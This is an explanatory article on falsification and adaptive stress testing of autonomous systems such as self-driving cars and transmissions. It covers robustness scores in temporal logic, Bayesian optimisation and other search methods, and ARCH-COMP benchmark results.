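# Adaptive stress testing and falsification of sequential autonomous systems

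## The problem of finding rare failures in systems that act over many steps

Falsification and adaptive stress testing are automated methods for finding sequences of events that make an autonomous system fail in simulation. Engineers developed them for aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving cars and other systems in which software controls a physical process over many time steps. Such a system seldom fails by the time it is close to release, and the remaining failures tend to require particular events in a particular order, such as a pedestrian speeding up just as a sensor misjudges her position. Both methods search for these sequences because random testing may take a very long time to find one.

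### A car, a pedestrian and the vocabulary of testing

Several papers from Stanford University use the same small example. A car drives towards a marked crosswalk on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction, and a pedestrian starts to cross. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes the scene in enough detail to illustrate the field's terms.

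The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle software or agent whose failures the tester wants to find. Here it is the car's driving software, which adapts the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a vehicle at a safe distance behind the one in front. Koren and colleagues made the formula treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front, so that the car stops at the crosswalk. The software does not respond to pedestrians until they step into the road, so someone who moves quickly off the kerb can end up in front of a car that has not begun to brake. The researchers acknowledge that this design is unsafe, but their aim was to provoke bad driving, so they did not need a safe one.

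The *simulator* is the program that runs the system under test together with a model of its environment, in this case the road, the sensors and the pedestrian. A *disturbance* is anything uncertain in that environment that the tester can set at each step. At the crosswalk, one disturbance consists of six numbers, of which two are the components of the pedestrian's acceleration and four are errors added to the car's measurements of her position and velocity. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution of disturbances in normal operation. Koren and colleagues chose a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which assumes that pedestrians on average hold their course. They concede that real behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

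A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, disturbances and actions in one run of the simulator. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) let each run last up to 50 time steps. The *failure event* is the condition that the tester chooses before testing to count as failure, here a collision between a car and a pedestrian. Because a collision depends on the behavior of both, it cannot be found by examining the driving software alone.

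A single recorded run is also enough to establish a collision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. One counterexample refutes a safety property, but no finite run can refute a liveness property with no deadline, because the good event might still happen later.

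A tester who treats a system as a *black box* uses only its inputs and outputs, either because the internals are unknown or because they are too complex to reason about. The simulator then needs only three operations. The first resets it to its initial state, the second advances it one step under a given disturbance and returns the step's probability and whether the failure event has occurred, and the third reports whether the run is over. These are enough because the disturbances account for all the randomness in the run. The same starting state and disturbances always produce the same trajectory, so the tester can use the list of past disturbances in place of the hidden state. As Koren and Kochenderfer point out, this requires the system under test to be deterministic. Some simulators do not let the tester set the disturbances directly but may still accept a *seed*, the integer that fixes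 their random draws, so that the same seed gives the same disturbance.

The search algorithm or learned policy that chooses the disturbances is called the *adversary*. It may serve any of three goals.

### Three tasks

Write x for the sequence of disturbances in a run, f(x) for the sequence of states that results, and p(x) for the probability of x under the disturbance model. Corso and colleagues define the tasks as follows:

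- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates the specification.
- Finding the most likely failure: among all x for which f(x) violates the specification, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Estimating the failure probability: compute P = E[1{f(x) violates the specification}], the average, over sequences drawn from the disturbance model, of a quantity that equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other.

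Falsification produces a counterexample that an engineer can replay and debug. It needs no disturbance model, only limits on what the adversary may do. But in many domains, the adversary can almost always cause some failure within those limits. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, a crash no driver could avoid. Similarly, the pedestrian at the crosswalk can jump in front of the car when it is too late to stop. A falsification tool can correctly return either case as a failure, but the designer learns nothing from it.

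The most likely failure is more useful because it is the least far-fetched under the disturbance model. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that it bounds the likelihood of failures, since no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each failing trajectory separately, not to their total probability. For example, one car might have a single failing trajectory, with probability one in a million, while another has 100,000 failing trajectories, each with probability one in ten million. The second car's most likely failure is ten times less likely than the first car's, yet the second car fails in one run out of a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often. With continuous disturbances, p(x) is a density, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer also warn that the method requires accurate models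 of everyone in the scene and that the search can converge on a local optimum. If it does, the failure it returns is not the most likely one, and its likelihood does not bound that of other failures.

Acceptance and certification call for a failure probability. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a plain-language account of the field, observes that nobody can guarantee the safety of a complex autonomous system in every physical situation, so we have to judge whether it is safe enough. We can use the failure probability to make that judgment if the disturbance model is right. If real pedestrians lunge into the road ten times as often as the Gaussian predicts, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the simulation will reveal the error.

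### How many trajectories, and how many runs

When a pedestrian can change course at every step, the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of steps. A tester could shrink the problem by assuming that the pedestrian walks in a straight line and simulating a few thousand walking speeds. Koren and Kochenderfer reject this shortcut because pedestrians do not always walk straight, and the neglected paths may be the ones that lead into a sensor's blind spot.

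Suppose a pedestrian has only five options at each step: hold course, speed up, slow down, veer left or veer right. There are 25 possible sequences over two steps and 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, over fifty. A computer that simulated a million runs a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to try them all. Adding a second pedestrian with the same options squares the number of sequences. Five options is also a drastic simplification. If each step instead involves six continuous numbers, a 50-step run is a point in a 300-dimensional space.

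That rules out trying everything. Random sampling is another matter, since its cost depends on how rare failures are. *Direct Monte Carlo* means running the system on disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, with no guidance, and counting the failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the rest, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs

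(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs. The number of runs depends on p, not on the number of possible trajectories, so adding a second pedestrian would require no extra runs if p stayed the same. If p is 1 in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million runs. At one second each, these take nine and a half years of computing and may produce only one failure.

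The same inequality also bounds p when n runs produce no failure. Any p above about 3/n would have made that result less than 5% likely, so the tester can exclude such values at the 95% confidence level. Thirty thousand runs without a failure therefore support the claim that p is below about 1 in 10,000, but no stronger claim. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is routinely used in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists apply it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect, since the drug may still cause it.

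The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, asks how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message by Smith (2018) to a system safety mailing list, quotes the study's figure of 275 million miles without a failure for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly 3/p. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Simulation is cheaper and faster and harms nobody, but it requires just as many miles.

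The bound of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent draws from the disturbance model and the system does not change while they are collected. If a guided search tries a million disturbance sequences and finds no failure, we cannot infer that p is below 3 in a million, because the search did not sample those sequences at the rates at which they occur in normal operation. Estimating p from guided runs requires a correction such as importance sampling, which reweights each run by how much more or less likely the search made it.

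### What proof offers and search gives up

Formal verification can show that a system has no failures, which sampling and falsification in general cannot. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and then either proves that the safety property holds or has a program check every state and path. If the property does not hold, some of these methods produce a counterexample. The analysis has to account for every possible execution, which is difficult for large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have verified properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for these techniques. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), a group that includes engineers from Toyota, write in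 *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* that many industrial designs are too complex for formal verification of system-level properties, and offer falsification as the practical approach.

Searching for failures does not guarantee safety as a proof would. Finding a failure shows conclusively that the simulated system can fail. If the search finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor, and Stanford AI Lab lists how confident anyone can be of a system's safety in that case as an unsolved problem. However, a simulator can run the actual software, while a proof may cover only a simplified version that leaves out the part containing the failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who write about autonomous vehicles, suggest that combining evidence from operation with evidence from other forms of verification could support claims of reliability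 that testing alone could never support. They consider how to do so in a statistically principled way an open question.

### Where the methods came from

Falsification tools for control systems appeared around 2010. Annapureddy and colleagues published a search method modelled on ant colonies in 2010, and in 2011 they presented S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for failures using general-purpose optimisation algorithms. Such tools minimise *robustness*, a number that measures how far a run was from violating its specification. Ten years later, *ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst, 2021), the report of a competition among falsification tools, still included S-TaLiRo among the entrants it discussed, along with Breach, another optimisation-based tool.

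Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing at an avionics conference in 2015 as a way to test aircraft collision avoidance software. According to a later, fuller account by Lee and colleagues, existing falsification algorithms look for the failure with the lowest robustness, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. It uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to choose the disturbances at each step, with a reward that depends on both whether a failure occurs and how probable the disturbances are. Researchers applied the method to driving in 2018.

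The survey by Corso and colleagues (2021) brought these lines of work together under the three tasks. Three of its five authors have since written a textbook with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which treats falsification and failure probability estimation in the same framework as formal methods. MIT Press has announced the hardback for about 10 November 2026, but the programme of JuliaCon (2025) already described the book as available free as a PDF.

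## Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search that learns from earlier runs needs results that differ between runs. If the simulator reports only whether a failure occurred, every run before the first failure gives the same result. A run in which the car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres counts as a pass, and so does one in which the pedestrian never leaves the kerb, so the results give no basis for preferring one sequence of disturbances to the other. Falsification tools therefore give each run a graded score and look for disturbances that lower it.

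Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) measured how much a graded score helps in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*. They simulated a car with an automatic transmission and required its engine speed to reach 2,000 revolutions per minute at some point within T seconds. An optimiser searched for throttle and brake inputs that kept the engine below that speed throughout, running up to 1,000 simulations per attempt. When the score was 100 for any pass and −100 for any failure, the optimiser succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with T = 20, 3 with T = 30 and none with T = 40. With a graded score, it succeeded in 20, 19 and 14 attempts respectively.

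### Requirements as formulas

To compute a graded score, a program needs an exact statement of the requirement. Testers of physical systems often write it in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements are comparisons such as "speed < 120", which the tester can combine with "not", "and" and "or". Three further operators refer to time, and each can carry a time window in seconds:

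- always[0,20] (speed < 120): the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- eventually[0,100] (distance to goal < 10): the vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the first 100 seconds.
- (speed < 20) until[0,30] (road clear): the road clears within 30 seconds, and the car stays below 20 until it does.

The time window sets a deadline for "eventually," so a single run can show that such a requirement was violated. A vehicle violates the requirement above if it has not come within 10 feet of its goal after 100 seconds.

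Robustness turns such a formula into a number. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed it for metric temporal logic, a related language, and later work on falsification also draws on Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The definition is recursive, which means that a program scores the comparisons first and then combines the results according to the structure of the formula. If ρ(A) is the robustness of A, the rules at time t are:

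| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| v < c | c − v(t) |
| v > c | v(t) − c |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always[a,b] A | the smallest ρ(A) between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] A | the largest ρ(A) between t + a and t + b |

An "and" gets the lower of its two parts' scores, because it fails if either part fails, while an "or" gets the higher, because it fails only if both do. "Always" extends "and" to every moment in the window, so it takes the lowest score there, and "eventually" extends "or" in the same way and takes the highest. For "A until B", the program takes each moment in the window, finds the smaller of ρ(B) at that moment and the lowest ρ(A) up to then, and keeps the largest of these values.

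For the 20-second speed limit, the robustness is the smallest value of 120 − speed(t) in the window, which is 120 minus the peak speed. A run that peaks at 112 scores 8, while one that peaks at 123 scores −3 and is a counterexample. A score of exactly zero does not show whether the run met the limit, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies the same requirement to a standard simulation of a car. The requirement covers only the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early in the run and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in that period and the robustness is 0.42, although the car exceeds 120 shortly after the period ends. Full throttle throughout brings the speed to 120.2 and the robustness to −0.21. A pass/fail score would not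 show that the first run came so close to failure.

### When the units decide the score

The minimum works poorly when the parts of a requirement have different units. Suppose that speed must stay below 120 and engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute. A run in which they peak at 112 and 4,450 has margins of 8 and 300, so its robustness is 8. If the adversary then finds inputs that push the engine to 4,740 while the speed still peaks at 112, the engine's margin shrinks to 10 but the robustness is still 8. Until engine speed passes 4,742, the score doesn't reflect any progress toward the engine's limit.

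Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It also affects requirements of the form "if A, then B". Most requirements in industry have this form, they say, and the logic treats it as "not A, or B". In their example, the car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine speed exceeds 4,000. The robustness at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − engine speed and speed − 20. At an engine speed of 3,000, the robustness is 1,000 whether the car is standing still or travelling at 200. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise it to 60,000 for the same behaviour.

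One remedy is to rescale the variables so that their margins are similar in size. Corso and colleagues note that this requires the range of each variable, which the tester may not know in advance. Rescaling can also make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues took five versions of a requirement that engine speed stay below 4,780 and speed stay below a limit between 133 and 137. They multiplied the speed and its limit by different factors, then ran the falsification tool Breach and their own method, which uses a bandit algorithm, 30 times each on every version.

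| Speed multiplied by | Breach: average successes out of 30 | Bandit method: average successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Breach found almost no failures with a factor of 10, even though that factor makes the two margins comparable, as rescaling is meant to do. Zhang and colleagues monitored one of these searches and saw that Breach was looking for inputs that would push the engine past 4,780, which is impossible in this model. A factor of 0.01 probably helped because it made the speed margin so small that the score nearly always depended on speed, the only part of the requirement that could fail. The best scale therefore depends on which part can fail, and a tester seldom knows that before the search.

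The bandit method avoids combining the margins. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler must find which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Zhang and colleagues treat each part of the requirement as a machine, which the algorithm plays by searching for a violation of that part alone. The reward is the fraction by which the search has lowered that part's robustness so far. If the speed margin has fallen from 40 to 10, the reward is 0.75, whatever the unit of speed. The algorithm favours the part with the higher reward but adds a bonus for parts it has tried less often, so it does not stop searching either too soon.

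A requirement whose two parts are joined by "or" needs an extra step because both parts must fail at the same moment. The method scores one part only at moments when the run already violates the other, which helps only if each part is fairly easy to violate separately. In the original units, the bandit method found failures more often on average than Breach for all 11 requirements in the benchmark. It handles only requirements with two parts, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

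Eddeland and colleagues tried a different rule for "and". When both parts hold, with margins x and y, the score is 1/(1/x + 1/y), which responds to both margins but more strongly to the smaller one. If the other margin is 8, the score now falls from 7.8 to 4.4 as the engine's margin shrinks from 300 to 10. The score still depends on the choice of units. If engine speed is measured in revolutions per hour instead of per minute, the same change lowers the score only from 8.0 to 7.9.

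The new rule did not consistently outperform the minimum. On a requirement with five conditions about which gear the car should be in, it led to a failure in 15 of 20 attempts, against 4 for the minimum. On a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones, it succeeded 20 times and the minimum 12 times, but these figures were reversed when the researchers allowed a wider range of inputs. They conclude that the better rule depends on both the requirement and the system, which makes the choice very difficult when the system is a black box.

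### Miss distance

For a simple failure event such as a collision, a tester can write a score by hand. Corso and colleagues report that a common choice is the *miss distance*, which for two vehicles is the distance between them at their closest approach. This score is easy to compute and needs no temporal logic, but it may not match the failure event.

Aircraft collision avoidance shows the difference. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. If h and v are the two separations, the robustness at each moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, and the score of the run is the lowest value it reaches. Consider two encounters:

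| Separation at closest approach | Near mid-air collision? | Robustness | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 feet horizontal, 90 feet vertical | yes | −10 | 459 feet |
| 0 feet horizontal, 150 feet vertical | no | 50 | 150 feet |

Straight-line distance makes the harmless encounter look about three times as close to disaster as the failure. The simulator still records the failure, but a search that minimises this distance may favour encounters in which one aircraft passes directly over the other. A tester can reduce the problem by dividing horizontal separation by 500 and vertical separation by 100 before combining them.

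Robustness has the opposite fault, since it can stay the same when the aircraft get closer. For aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, robustness is 1,500, and it remains 1,500 if they move to the same altitude. That move reduces the straight-line distance slightly and the rescaled distance by more, so both measures give the search at least some reward for it.

### Flat and misleading scores

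A search also stalls when many different runs have the same score. Because "always" scores a run only by its worst moment, a run that comes close to failure twice scores the same as one that comes equally close once. The additive rule of Eddeland and colleagues distinguishes these two runs. But although a higher score is supposed to mean a safer run, the rule can score a run that nearly fails after a long safe stretch higher than one that never comes so close.

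Some requirements have no useful margin. A car is either in fourth gear or not, so a formula that forbids fourth gear can have only two scores. Eddeland and colleagues found that robustness did no better than pass/fail scoring for that requirement. In three settings, robustness led to 0, 9 and 17 failures in 20 attempts, and pass/fail scoring led to 0, 11 and 16. A requirement can also lose its margin because of how it is written. Engineers at Volvo write requirements as diagrams whose output at each moment is 1 or 0, and a formula that refers only to this output loses the margins of the underlying speeds. The researchers therefore built a program that translates the diagrams into temporal logic, and used it on 94 requirements for an electric motor and a battery.

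Logically equivalent wordings of a requirement can also give the same run different scores. "If A then B, otherwise C" can be written as "A and B, or not A and C" or as "if A then B, and if not A then C". If A holds with a margin of 1 and B and C each hold with a margin of 5, the robustness is 1 under the first wording and 5 under the second.

A score that varies between runs can still lead the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a tester scores runs at the crosswalk by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. A pedestrian who steps out early might make the car stop two metres away, while one who dashes out late might cross four metres ahead of a car that has not begun to brake. At 25 miles per hour, that car is less than half a second from hitting the late pedestrian, but her run gets the safer score. A search guided by this score will therefore produce more runs in which the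 car stops safely.

Eddeland and colleagues built a small system to show how much this can hinder a search. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when both are at or above a threshold. Among inputs that pass, robustness is lowest when both are 0, the point farthest from the failures. With a threshold of 0.9, robustness is 4 at that point and about 14 just outside the failing region. The search guided by robustness found a failure in 3 of 20 attempts, while the search using pass/fail scoring found one in all 20. The example is artificial, but a tester who cannot see inside a system cannot rule out similar behavior. The researchers recommend that every evaluation of a falsification method include pass/fail scoring, a baseline they say earlier work had overlooked.

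A search can depend less on the score if it has more information about each run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs, and gave it the variable names, the output of earlier runs and the moment that determined each score. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, it typically found a failure in the first simulation, before it had received any score. The benchmarks are public, and some have failures that are easy to guess, such as breaking a speed limit at full throttle, so the advantage may be smaller on an unfamiliar system.

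### Failures that nobody can score

A tester could also state a requirement in natural language or through human preferences, both of which Corso and colleagues call highly expressive. Testers often prefer formulas because they are less ambiguous and a program can evaluate them efficiently. But a requirement that a car drive considerately includes no variable or threshold, so anyone writing a formula for it has to guess what it means. The same difficulty arises for language model agents, which may fail in the text they write or the tools they call.

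Testers can sometimes construct a score without a formula. For controllers that fail to settle on a steady value, Corso and colleagues cite proposals that include neural networks and other learned functions. A learned score can be flat or misleading like any other, and its errors are harder to spot than those in a formula an engineer can read. Where no usable score exists, testers can use pass/fail results or a method such as Go-Explore, which can search without a measure of closeness to failure.

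## Bayesian optimization and other search over whole input signals

Most falsification tools use numerical optimisation to search for low robustness. The tester describes the simulator's whole input as a list of numbers, and an optimiser looks for the list that gives the lowest robustness. The optimiser chooses every number before each simulation starts, so it cannot react to anything that happens during the run.

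### From a signal to a list of numbers

A driver can move the throttle at any moment of a 50-second drive, so describing its position completely would take infinitely many numbers. Tools avoid this by using *control points*. The optimiser sets the signal's value at a few fixed moments, and a fixed rule fills in the values between them.

The automatic transmission benchmark, the simulated car from the previous section, has a throttle that ranges from 0 to 100 and a brake that ranges from 0 to 325. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle, 8.3 seconds apart, and three for the brake, 25 seconds apart, as the tool Ψ-TaLiRo does. Each signal is a smooth curve that passes through its control points without overshooting them. Each test is therefore described by ten numbers, or a point in a ten-dimensional box.

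The run that broke the 20-second speed limit in the previous section has the input list (100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0). In the run that narrowly kept to the limit, only the first three numbers are 100 and the rest are 0. The fourth throttle point is at 25 seconds, after the requirement has expired, but setting it to 0 makes the throttle start to fall at 16.7 seconds, which is enough to prevent the failure. The last two throttle points have no effect on the first 20 seconds. An optimiser that receives only the numbers has to run simulations to find this out.

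The control points also determine which failures a search can find. With brake points 25 seconds apart, no test can include a one-second tap on the brake. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the input format matters, with competition results for two formats. In the free format, entrants choose their own control points and interpolation. In the stepped format, the transmission's inputs stay constant between jumps, which can happen at most once every five seconds.

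One requirement is that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the free format, random sampling found a violation in one of ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. In the stepped format, it found one in every attempt, after 20.5 simulations on average. For the same requirement on second gear, the free format was easier, with an average of 4.1 simulations against 74.1 in the stepped format. Random sampling does no optimising, so these differences come from the format alone. Fixing the format in advance may therefore make a failure hard to find. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a method that does not fix the parameterisation in advance.

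### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of all earlier simulations to choose the next one. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a few initial inputs spread over the box and compute their robustness.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the robustness of any input, with a measure of uncertainty.
3. Rate untested inputs with an *acquisition rule*, which combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number.
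4. Simulate the input with the best rating.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the model and return to step 3, stopping when a simulation fails or the budget runs out.

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the scores of different inputs as correlated Gaussian variables. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between the scores of any two inputs (*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, 2022). With common kernels, the scores of nearby inputs are highly correlated, and the correlation falls as the inputs get farther apart.

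With a single simulation the calculation is short. Suppose that the model starts by predicting a score of m for every input, with standard deviation s, and that the simulation scores y. For an untested input whose score has correlation r with the tested one, the new prediction and standard deviation are

mean = m + r(y − m), deviation = s√(1 − r²).

Suppose m is 30, s is 10, and the first simulation scores 10. A nearby input with a correlation of 0.9 then has a predicted score of 12 and a deviation of 4.4. A distant input with a correlation of 0.1 has a predicted score of 28 and a deviation of almost 10, so we have learned very little about it from the simulation. With more simulations the formula involves matrices, but the principle is the same.

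A common acquisition rule is the *lower confidence bound*, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the lowest value wins. Take a multiple of 2 and two candidates:

| Candidate | Mean | Deviation | Mean − 2 × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The optimiser simulates B, although A has the lower predicted score. This is sensible for falsification, where only a score below zero counts. If the model is right, B has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below zero, while A's chance is about one in 3.5 million.

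Suppose B then scores 7. The simulator is deterministic, so no uncertainty remains at B and its rating rises from 0 to 7. The model also revises its predictions for inputs near B. If A is far enough away to keep its rating of 3, and no other candidate rates lower, the optimiser simulates A next. A smaller multiple makes the search explore less. With 0.5 instead of 2, A would have rated 4.5 and B 6, so the optimiser would have simulated A first.

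### When it pays and when it fails

All this calculation is worthwhile when a simulation takes much longer than refitting the model. Some industrial models take hours to simulate once. At one hour each, 1,500 simulations take two months, so avoiding even a few dozen matters. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, the subject of the 2022 paper, saves more time by combining fast, less accurate simulations with slow, accurate ones. If a simulation takes a fraction of a second, a tester may do better to spend the calculation time running random inputs.

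The method also needs few dimensions, because the model learns from nearby inputs and these become sparser with every added control point. A grid with only three values for each of the transmission's ten numbers would take 59,049 simulations. Another ARCH-COMP benchmark has a throttle and a brake with 20 segments each in the stepped format, and the same grid over those 40 numbers would take about 10¹⁹. Bayesian optimisation doesn't need a full grid, but with so many dimensions most of the box is far from every simulated input, and the model's predictions there are no better than its starting guess. *An Active Learning Approach* reports this problem and also finds that predictions take more computation as the number of past simulations grows.

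Bayesian optimization also struggles with discontinuous scores, because common kernels assume that a small change in the input changes the score only slightly. Requirements about gears break this assumption, since their robustness is constant across some regions of the input space and jumps suddenly between them. Within a flat region, the predicted score is the same everywhere, so the acquisition rule picks the inputs farthest from those already tested. At a jump, a smooth model blurs the boundary, which may be where the failures start.

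One variant built for these cases is Part-X, one of two optimisers that the Ψ-TaLiRo team entered in the competition. It divides the box into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each, so the score needs to be continuous only locally. In the free format, it found a violation of the speed limit of 120 in all ten attempts, after 34.9 simulations on average. It did less well on the gear requirements, finding a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in three of ten attempts and no violation of the first-gear one.

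Part-X also estimates what share of the input box leads to failure, with a 95% confidence interval. One benchmark requirement is that five cars in a line stay at least 7.5 units apart. For this requirement in the free format, the reported interval ran from zero to zero, even though Part-X had found failures in nine of ten attempts. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth, and such an interval clearly does not prove that a system is safe.

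The team's other optimiser, ConBO-LS, is designed to reduce the computation needed to test many requirements. It searches for a violation of any requirement, drops each requirement once it finds a violation, and continues with the rest, so that one simulation can provide information about all of them.

### Annealing, cross-entropy and evolution

Several older methods search the same box without a statistical model of the score.

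*Simulated annealing* keeps one current input and proposes a random change to it. The search accepts any change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises the score by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. For example, it accepts an increase of 2 with probability 61% at a temperature of 4, but only 2% at 0.5. The search can therefore climb out of a local minimum early on, and later it settles into one. Each decision uses only two scores, so the method needs little computation but ignores most of the information from earlier simulations.

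The *cross-entropy method* keeps a probability distribution over inputs. It might draw 100 inputs, keep the ten with the lowest robustness, fit a new distribution to those ten and draw again. The distribution moves towards inputs with low robustness and narrows. If it narrows too early, it can miss a failure elsewhere in the box.

Evolutionary search also improves a population of inputs from one generation to the next. Falsification tools often use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws each generation from a Gaussian distribution and gradually learns which numbers should change together, such as more throttle with less brake. Both CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method use only the order of the scores, so doubling every score has no effect. On a plateau, however, the scores are all equal and give neither method a ranking to use.

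S-TaLiRo and Breach made these methods widely available, and much of the current competition field descends from the two tools. S-TaLiRo offers several optimisers, including simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, and Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python counterpart. ATheNA uses S-TaLiRo to compute robustness, averages it with a score an engineer writes by hand for each requirement, and minimises the result by simulated annealing. ForeSee extends Breach. To avoid comparing margins in different units, it uses a tree search to choose which parts of a requirement to score, then runs CMA-ES on them. Its developers provide only CMA-ES because they found it performed best.

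Other tools replace the simulator with a fast approximation, called a *surrogate*, for most of the search. ARIsTEO, an extension of S-TaLiRo, fits a surrogate to a few simulations, looks for a failure in it and checks that failure on the simulator. If the failure is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the new data to improve the surrogate. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), by Kundu, Gon and Ray, surveys these tools and describes one called FlexiFal, which can use a decision tree as its surrogate. FReaK fits a linear model, computes the states that the model can reach, and uses an exact solver to find the trajectory through them with the lowest robustness. Peltomäki and Porres (2023), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, train a generative model to produce counterexamples directly.

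### The ARCH-COMP results

The 2026 competition had eight entrants. The benchmarks included the transmission, an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground collision avoidance, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, each normally limited to 1,500 simulations. The organisers independently checked many of the reported failures.

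The table gives results for five of the ten transmission requirements in the stepped format. Each cell shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those successful attempts. The gear requirements are the 2.5-second rule described above. The requirement in the last column is that the car stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds.

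| Search | Speed below 120 | Engine below 4,750 | First gear | Fourth gear | Slow engine, low speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (47.9) | 10 (472.2) |
| ATheNA: simulated annealing | 0 | 10 (83.4) | 10 (85.9) | 10 (119.0) | 9 (293.6) |
| ForeSee: CMA-ES | 8 (472.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (252.4) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo: Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (37.4) | 6 (782.2) |
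| CRLFal: reinforcement learning | 10 (30.7) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (53.3) |
| GLLMPro: language model | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (161.0) | 9 (316.7) |

Random sampling found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every attempt. Most of these failures are therefore common, and the benchmark mainly measures how quickly a tool finds them.

The speed limit is the exception. None of 15,000 randomly sampled inputs in the stepped format broke it, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 5,000 such inputs do. The failing inputs appear to lie in a small corner of the box, near full throttle and no brake. Simulated annealing never reached that corner, even though ATheNA's hand-written score rewards that combination.

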